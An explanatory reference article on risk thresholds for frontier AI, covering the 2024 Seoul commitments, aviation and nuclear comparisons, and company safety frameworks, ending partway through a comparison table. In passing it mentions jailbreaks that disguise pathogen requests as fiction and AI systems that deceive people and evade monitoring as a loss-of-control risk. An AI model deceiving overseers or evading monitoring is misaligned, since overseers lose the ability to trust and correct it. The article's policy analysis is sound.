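# Intolerable-risk thresholds for frontier AI in policy since 2023

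## What an intolerable-risk threshold is and how it can be stated

An intolerable-risk threshold for AI is a limit, set in advance, above which the risk from a model is unacceptable unless its developer reduces it. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised in Seoul to set such limits for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The limits concern severe harms, such as terrorists acquiring a biological weapon with a model's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems escaping human control. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, which is one reason to set the limit before a model is ready to sell.

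Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A plague that would kill millions but has almost no chance of happening may be a smaller risk than a fault that kills ten people every month. Anyone setting a threshold for intolerable risk therefore has to address both, and with AI the likelihood is usually harder to estimate.

### Four ways to state the limit

The table below shows four ways to state a limit for the same hazard, in which someone uses an AI model to make and release a pathogen that kills 1,000 or more people. The hazard and the numbers are hypothetical.

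| Kind of threshold | The rule | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Test a model for biological dangers if its training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. | How much calculation the training takes |
| Capability threshold | Do not release a model without extra safeguards if it can guide someone with one undergraduate biology course through making a known pathogen. | What the model can do |
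| Harm threshold | Do not release a model that could help someone kill 1,000 or more people with a pathogen. | Whether harm on that scale is possible |
| Risk threshold | Do not release a model that adds more than 1 in 5,000 a year to the chance of a pathogen attack that kills 1,000 or more people. | How likely harm on that scale is |

Compute appeals to regulators because developers can count it easily and forecast it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and an American executive order, no longer in force, set reporting duties at 10²⁶. But compute is only a proxy for potential harm. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but neither relationship always holds. A developer with better methods may get a dangerous model out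 of less compute, and a very large model may contain almost no information about pathogens. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a model is safe to release.

A capability threshold removes one of those steps. Testers can check whether a model can coach a novice through a laboratory procedure, which bears directly on biological weapons. But capability is still a proxy, because the harm also depends on how many people want to mount an attack, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society can defend itself.

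Some arithmetic shows how much these facts matter. Suppose that 20 people a year would seriously attempt an attack and that 1 in 10 of them can get past the developer's access controls. Suppose the model adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that any one of those people makes and releases the pathogen, and that half of all releases go on to kill 1,000 people. The added risk is then about

20 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/1,000 a year,

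or five times the limit in the table. (Strictly this is an expected number of attacks, but at values so small it hardly differs from a probability.) If the developer lets anyone download the model, the access term rises from 1/10 to 1 and the risk to 1 in 100 a year. If the developer keeps its controls and governments stockpile a vaccine that cuts the last term from 1/2 to 1/50, the risk falls to 1 in 25,000 a year, well inside the limit. The model has exactly the same capabilities in all three cases, so a capability threshold treats them alike.

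A company can also do the calculation in reverse. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it first set a risk threshold, then build a risk model (a map of the paths from a model's abilities to harm) and use it to find the capability at which risk would pass the limit. On the invented figures, with the access controls but no vaccine, a model reaches the limit once it adds 1 in 5,000 to each attacker's chance of success. Without the controls, it reaches the limit at 1 in 50,000. A capability threshold derived this way is based on a probability, unlike one chosen because the capability sounds alarming. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely that was. The researchers would still base most decisions on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

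A harm threshold specifies the size of the harm but expresses its likelihood only through a word such as "could". Read strictly, that word rules out a great deal, since a textbook or a search engine could also help someone kill 1,000 people, but read loosely it rules out almost nothing until the deaths have happened. Specifying the size is still useful, because a probability is not much use without it.

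### A test for a quantified acceptable-risk level

Companies, governments and academics have written many AI thresholds since 2023, and one question to put to each is whether it amounts to a quantified acceptable-risk level. To pass, a threshold needs four elements:

- a harm of stated size;
- a maximum probability or frequency for that harm;
- a period or unit of activity over which the probability runs;
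- a consequence when the risk exceeds the limit.

This test is original to this reference and is modeled on older safety regulation. Only the risk threshold in the table passes, because it includes a harm (1,000 deaths), a probability (1 in 5,000), a period (a year), and a consequence (no release).

A threshold should state the period its probability covers. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year grows to about 26 per cent over 30 years, while the total risk from a 1 per cent chance per model depends on how many models companies release. A threshold should also state what happens when it is exceeded, because a number that changes nobody's conduct is only an estimate. A limit can pass this test and still be far too lax or rest on unreliable estimates, and a capability threshold that fails it may still stop a dangerous release.

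American aviation regulation shows how such a threshold can be stated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". Catastrophic means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. At that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours over its working life would have roughly a 1 in 10 chance of suffering a given failure. A manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the rule before the FAA will approve it.

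The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when the British regulators who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of an aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight-hours for such accidents. Checking every hazard against that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight-hours. This last limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft.

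The FAA treats the one-in-a-billion figure as guidance, not as law or a goal for accident rates. A manufacturer may calculate a lower probability and still fall short if experience shows that the failure can occur. The rule separately forbids designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states its risk thresholds as yearly probabilities. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020) gives inspectors a "basic safety level" of 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk that accidents at a nuclear site kill a given person outside it. ONR regards the risk as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between the two figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable". (The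 legal duty still applies below the lower figure, but inspectors need not press for further reductions there.) ONR sets a separate level of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people, because one disaster that kills hundreds alarms a society more than the same number of deaths one at a time.

Exceeding the basic safety level has firm but not automatic consequences. ONR expects any new facility to meet the level. The operator of an older plant that does not meet it may keep the plant running only by showing that there is no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term, and inspectors should ask for a longer-term plan and consider shutting the plant down. The framework behind the levels has no legal status; the legal requirement is the "reasonably practicable" standard. ONR also warns inspectors against negotiating over a calculation to bring a risk estimate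 just under the level, because a small revision to the estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe.

ONR is rewriting these principles. Its 2026 consultation draft of the *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* renames the numerical targets "risk indicators" but keeps the boundary for the public at 1 in 10,000 a year. The draft describes operation above a basic safety level as an unacceptable level of risk. The final version was due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

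### Thresholds before Seoul

AI companies began publishing thresholds in the autumn of 2023, and the first ones were based on capabilities. That September, ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities, outlined the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". It had already helped Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, write one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

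Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. For the second condition, Anthropic gave a figure of 50 per cent success on a list of test tasks, which measures the model's performance rather than the probability of harm.

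In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the next level. It defined catastrophe with examples such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy therefore specified a size of harm and a real consequence, but the consequence was triggered by a capability, and Anthropic wrote "substantially" where a probability would be needed. Anthropic might move a model down a level if defences against biological or cyber attack improved, but not merely because another company had released something equally dangerous.

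The British government was meanwhile preparing an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed nine voluntary practices for companies. Its section on "responsible capability scaling" described companies that set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, reassess the residual risk (the risk that remains after those safeguards), and are prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

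Much of the advice was about making thresholds hard to fudge. Different observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model had crossed one, and companies could set lower buffer thresholds to avoid overshooting the serious ones. But the UK government tied its "risk thresholds" to dangerous capabilities, and its example of an objective had no number in it: to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It let companies choose between quantitative and qualitative criteria for accepting the remaining risk. Its example was "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that nuclear inspectors use alongside numbers, which the government did not provide.

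Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists five objectives for the meeting, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. Participants could reach that understanding without agreeing on how much of the risk to accept.

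OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. A model that gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known biological threat would rate medium. A model that let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create one would rate high, and a model that let anyone create one would rate critical. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would develop further only those that scored high or lower. It called the grades levels of risk, but Koessler and colleagues observe that they describe what a model can do. OpenAI also conceded that its estimates of where medium, high and critical begin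 were speculative.

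## What AI companies promised in Seoul in May 2024

By spring 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each adopted a safety framework, a published policy for assessing and responding to severe risks. The British and South Korean governments used the next international summit, the AI Seoul Summit, to get other companies to promise one too. On 21 May, the summit's opening day, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments drew on the three existing frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation.

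### Signatories, deadline and legal status

Nine of the sixteen were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added companies to the list on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as Nvidia and Magic of the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI of China, for a total of twenty.

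Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The original sixteen companies had almost nine months to do this, and four more joined three days before the deadline.

The companies call the commitments voluntary in the opening sentence. No law enforces them, and the text provides for no inspectors or penalties. The security engineer Joseph Thacker told Jackson (2024, *AI Seoul Summit*), "I didn't see any mention of consequences."

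The companies also affirmed existing good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses), protecting unreleased models from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The Guardian's *First Companies Sign Up to AI Safety Standards* (2024) reported criticism that the signatories had committed only to work towards sharing information, invest in cybersecurity and prioritise research. That account omits the most demanding part of the document, the promise about thresholds.

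### The promise, paragraph by paragraph

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text from the official page. The first five of the text's eight numbered paragraphs deal with assessing and limiting risk.

Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what a model can do, the context in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider, again "as appropriate", test results from outsiders, such as independent evaluators and its home government (the government of the country where it has its headquarters).

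Under paragraph II, each company "will" set out the point at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It will also check whether a model has passed that point and monitor how close it is. The wording is weaker for the other duties, which companies only "should" carry out. A company should take advice on the threshold from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and keep it in line with international agreements that its government has joined. It should also explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

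In paragraph III, the companies promise to describe the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds. These include changing how a model behaves and securing the weights of unreleased models. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's controls.)

If a model's risk meets or exceeds a threshold, paragraph IV allows the company to develop the model further or deploy it only if the company judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve that, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all. Stopping development matters as well as stopping release, because a thief could steal a dangerous model that the company has never released.

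In paragraph V, companies promised to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments, to monitor whether their safeguards remain adequate, and to add more when needed.

Paragraph II uses "threshold" to mean the level of risk at which a model needs safeguards, while paragraph IV uses it to mean the most risk that may remain once those safeguards are in place. A single risk threshold can serve both purposes. In the earlier pathogen example, the model that anyone could download exceeded the threshold, so it would need safeguards. Access controls alone left the risk too high for release, and it fell below the threshold only when a vaccine stockpile was added.

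A capability threshold is harder to apply when a model has safeguards. Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a company adds a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The underlying model still has the ability, so in one sense it remains over the threshold however good the filter is. The company could test the model with the filter on, much as OpenAI's 2023 framework graded models after safeguards. Or it could leave the threshold as it is and decide separately whether the filter is good enough. The commitments permit either approach, but the second requires the company to judge how much risk is acceptable, because the threshold does not specify that.

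### How a company can comply without a probability

According to a note at the end of the text, a company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment, other relevant risk factors, or any combination of these. The note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Because the items on this list are alternatives, an estimate of risk is optional. A hypothetical company could comply as follows:

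1. It sets its threshold at a model that can guide someone with one undergraduate biology course through making a known pathogen.
2. It explains that the biologists it consulted regard laboratory skill as the main obstacle for would-be attackers.
3. As an example of an intolerable situation, it describes a novice who uses the model to start an epidemic.
4. It tests the model by having volunteers attempt a harmless procedure that requires similar skills.
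5. If the model passes the threshold, the company adds a filter and tighter security, and a safety committee decides whether these are adequate. If the committee decides that they are not and cannot be made so, the company abandons the model.

This company has done what paragraphs I to IV require, and outsiders could check the volunteers' results. But nobody has estimated how likely an epidemic is, before or after the filter. The yearly risk could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 25,000, and the committee might approve the release in either case.

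The commitments therefore fall short of a quantified acceptable-risk level, because they require only one of its four elements, a consequence when risk exceeds the limit. A company may also state the other three (a size of harm, a maximum probability and a period) but need not. Koessler and colleagues, writing in the weeks after the summit, found it unclear whether companies' capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level.

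The condition about assessing breaches is also weaker than it looks, because the companies did not say who should be able to assess them. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government had advised setting thresholds so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether they had been breached. A threshold that only the company's own staff can check, using private tests, arguably meets the Seoul condition but would fall short of the UK's advice.

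### What each company decides for itself

The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" leaves out who does the deeming. In practice it is the company, since no one else has to approve the threshold. The text does not define "severe" or list the dangers that a framework must cover. A company could set its threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, and the main restraint would be the embarrassment of having to explain the choice in public. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* told readers that the thresholds would "be decided in France", but the companies had not promised to agree on common ones. (Governments made a separate promise, in a ministerial statement the next day, to work on shared thresholds.)

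The company also judges whether a risk is "adequately mitigated". Under paragraph IV, it may go ahead with a model if it assesses that the residual risk is low enough. In paragraph VIII, the signatories promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and safeguards, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, so a company whose best model trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model to test. But a model slightly behind the best may still be able to do serious harm. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

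Finally, the preamble allows companies to change their approaches to paragraphs I to VIII, given "the evolving state of the science", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. This is reasonable, since a company that discovers a better test should use it. But nobody has to approve a change, and the text does not rule out commercial reasons, so a company could raise its threshold just as its newest model approached it. Read literally, the clause might even let a company replace thresholds with another method, because thresholds appear in paragraph II and only the broader aims, such as managing risk effectively, stay fixed.

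Companies must at least make changes public, but paragraph VII limits their wider promise of openness. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate".

### Criticism, and the case for a public standard

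Critics mainly objected that the companies had set their own limits. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI's effects on society, told The Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide what is dangerous and what to do about it. She wanted institutions that would set the limits on behalf of the people affected.

Her colleague Matt Davies compared AI with medicines in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. Once governments gave drug regulators the power to keep a product off the market, companies had to produce evidence that satisfied the regulator. Under a voluntary system, he argued, AI companies have all the leverage "because they can simply decide to walk away". He also worried that if governments wait too long to add enforcement, they may inherit rules that the industry has largely written. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected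 by Data, a campaign group, called voluntary rules a classic way for powerful industries to stave off regulation.

The critics already had some evidence for their doubts. At Bletchley Park, four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of the four had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

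The government could argue that starting with a voluntary promise attracted companies from countries less willing to bind their national champions, most obviously Zhipu AI and the two Emirati signatories. Some supporters also expected laws to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

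Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety, even without enforcement. Companies had not previously promised to have a safety framework, but after Seoul anyone could compare what a signatory did with what it had signed. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), however, said the summit's agreements lacked enough detail to tell whether someone was even trying to follow them.

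Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, included a threshold and explained it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked within days of the deadline and found that most of the sixteen companies had not fully met the promise. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It is much harder for outsiders to judge from the commitments whether a threshold is low enough or a safeguard adequate, because the commitments contain no figure to compare it with.

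A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the limits of such a standard. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published a six-page safety document three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, the limited detail about outside testing, and Google's refusal to confirm whether the British government's institute had taken part. According to Nolan, Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the institute had tested its models.

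The lawmakers could cite a signed promise, which gave their complaint more force than a general appeal to responsibility. But the commitments do not define deployment or set a timetable for reporting on a particular model, so Google could call the first release a "preview" and still maintain that it had complied. In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish its safety reports on a set schedule.

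No one was responsible for settling the argument. In early July, about eight weeks before news of the letter, a member of Parliament asked the government to assess whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed Google's recently published framework, but did not say whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro and mentioned no penalty.

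## The thresholds the companies published

In March 2025, a few weeks after the Seoul deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The eight signatories without one were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of the eight had published one by December 2025, when METR compared the frameworks again.

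xAI met the deadline only with a draft. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened, the company wrote that it would choose its tests and set its thresholds for malicious use "in a future version". It published a finished framework that August.

The Midas Project found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met their promise. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, it records whether the companies wrote anything and grades what they wrote. Ten of the sixteen are on METR's list, so missing documents explain only part of the shortfall.

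METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that only eight included conditions for halting development, despite the Seoul promise to halt when safeguards fall short. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none.

### Thresholds based on capabilities

Most of the frameworks define their thresholds by dangerous capabilities. The large American developers all address biological weapons, which makes that hazard the clearest one to compare.

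Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. It sets one threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for such models. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users only, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways to get a model to ignore its rules).

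Another Anthropic threshold covers new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic assumes there are only hundreds. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It describes the attacker and the harm carefully but doesn't specify how likely the attack is.

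Anthropic comes closer to stating a probability when it describes the safeguards the whole industry should have. It says a developer should make a strong argument that its users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This standard concerns a change in likelihood, which is what a risk threshold limits. A company could therefore replace "significantly" with a figure such as 1 in 5,000 a year, but Anthropic does not give one.

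Anthropic does use figures in its threshold for automating AI research, which it set because a sudden acceleration could quickly bring on the other dangers. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' usual progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI models normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

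These figures measure the speed of research, not the chance of harm. They have also been hard to define precisely. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026, because readers could not tell whether it meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is met only if overall progress speeds up. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools restored it to that rate, the threshold would not be met, even though progress was twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

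OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four risk grades of 2023 with two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide, in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model, and must also have them while it develops a Critical one. The framework did not specify which safeguards would suffice at the Critical level, and committed OpenAI to halt further development until it specified them.

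The requirement depends mostly on what "sufficiently" means. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company's suggested safeguards against misuse point in reasonable directions, but it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

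OpenAI still used this framework in September 2026, when it classified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this level means the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had begun rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

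Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reached the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave people with low to medium resources uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so this wording looks like a risk threshold without numbers.

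It is also ambiguous, because "severe scale" could describe either the expected harm or the attack itself. If a model adds 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is 10 deaths a year, which may not be severe. But an attack that kills 10,000 people surely is, so whether the model crosses the threshold depends on the reading. Stating a probability would remove the ambiguity.

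Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April as version 3.1, keeps the critical levels and adds "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before the company deploys a model broadly. Since September 2025, the company's assessments have also included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Whether the risk is acceptable is the right question to ask about each model, but the company's own staff decide the answer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judges the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment and its limited external accountability.

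The frameworks that Amazon and Microsoft published in February 2025 follow the same pattern. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction beyond what other public tools offer, enabling a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Amazon will not deploy a model above the threshold without appropriate safeguards. Microsoft grades models from low to critical and requires further review and safeguards for the top two grades. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment.

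Naver, the South Korean internet company, re-tests its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. The sixfold threshold triggers testing but does not set a limit on how much risk Naver will accept.

### Deaths and dollars at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework contains what looks like a limit on harm. The company counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2023, it used the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals" rather than thousands.

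OpenAI uses the definition to decide which capabilities to track, not as a limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological weapons qualify as severe because they could kill thousands. OpenAI then checks whether a model has a tracked capability and, if it does, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

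OpenAI's threshold meets two parts of the four-part test for a quantified acceptable-risk level. It states the size of the harm and a consequence, but no maximum probability and no period. Suppose that one model creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, and another creates a 1 in a million chance. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year from the first and one death every 200 years from the second. Both attacks are equally "severe" under OpenAI's definition. The company's staff may well treat the two models differently, but their only basis for doing so would be the word "sufficiently".

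A threshold that sets a death toll without a probability also makes it hard to judge a safeguard. A filter that stops 99 attacks out of 100 makes a successful attack less likely, but a pathogen that gets past it kills as many people as before.

### Meta's outcomes

In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. It then described threat scenarios, the chains of events that could lead to each outcome, and considered how much a model would help someone carry one out.

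A model reached Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could produce a catastrophic outcome and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would then stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. A model that gave significant help but did not enable the whole scenario was high risk, and Meta would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

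Meta's 2026 successor framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps what the company calls an "outcomes-led approach". It adds loss of control to the existing risk categories of cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

This approach has an advantage over simply listing alarming capabilities. A company that starts from an outcome such as an epidemic has to explain how a model would contribute to it, and can drop a capability if the explanation fails. Meta also allowed that someone could complete a threat scenario without causing the catastrophe. If a model appeared to enable a scenario, the company would pause while it investigated what other obstacles to the catastrophe remained.

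But a threshold defined by an outcome still leaves out how likely that outcome is. "Uniquely enable" concerns whether an attacker could succeed with the model and not without it, so a scenario that one group might attempt in a century counts the same as one that ten groups are already attempting. The word "uniquely" also causes a problem when several companies sell similar models. If an attacker could use any of three equally capable models, arguably none of them uniquely enables the attack, although all three contribute to the danger.

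Meta's 2025 thresholds therefore resemble capability thresholds that are better explained. Meta names the kind of catastrophe it wants to prevent, but gives no number for its size, its probability or the time period.

### xAI's test scores

xAI is the only one of the five developers that set numerical limits on how its models behave in tests. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, the company described "quantitative thresholds" for two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. To deploy a system, xAI required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", which are requests for dangerous help. It also required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a set of tests that put a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

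Both limits look like the probabilities in a risk threshold. Each sets a maximum frequency per test question, and xAI should not deploy a system that exceeds it. But neither specifies how much harm, such as a number of deaths, would follow from an answered question. OpenAI, by contrast, specifies a definite harm but no probability.

The score would be more useful if xAI could connect it to harm, but that takes several more steps. Suppose that a would-be attacker needs an answer to one particular restricted question, and that each rewording of it has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

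1 − (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. After 50 attempts it is about 92 per cent. In practice the attempts are not independent. The filter may block every version of the most dangerous questions and let through only harmless ones, in which case the true risk is much lower. Or the 5 per cent that gets through may include the one step that attackers find hardest. The average score is the same in both cases.

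xAI did not specify whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied when people used jailbreaks, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. This matters because a model might refuse nearly all plain requests for help with a pathogen and still comply when someone disguises the request as fiction. The critique also calls the two limits nearly meaningless as evidence of safety.

The honesty limit is an even less direct measure of harm. A model that was dishonest in 49 per cent of the tests would pass. Loss of control depends on whether a system can deceive people in ways that matter, evade monitoring and act on its own. A model that can do those things may still be dangerous even if it seldom lies in conversation. xAI also did not treat the limit as absolute. It played down the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, saying that few people would use it as a general assistant.

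An earlier xAI draft, also titled *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) and dated 20 February, suggests how the company may have chosen its numbers. It listed a threshold of "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology, next to the average score of expert virologists, 22.1 per cent. Setting the threshold below the expert average makes sense if the worry is that a model will replace experts. But the comparison does not show how many more attacks would succeed if a model scored 15 per cent instead of 5.

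The company has since rewritten the document twice. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published on 31 December, sorts the behaviours xAI tests into three groups: weakness to abuse such as jailbreaks, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and bad uses. xAI also points out that a behaviour can affect some risks and not others. Better hacking skills, for example, make a rogue AI more dangerous but hardly change the risk of bioterrorism. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, keeps the three groups and borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice.

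### The frameworks side by side

The table compares the companies' thresholds for biological and similar weapons. Dates show which version the wording comes from.

| Company | Threshold | Metric | Required response | Halt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Capability | Keep or improve existing protections | None for this threshold; conditional delays for models that automate AI research |
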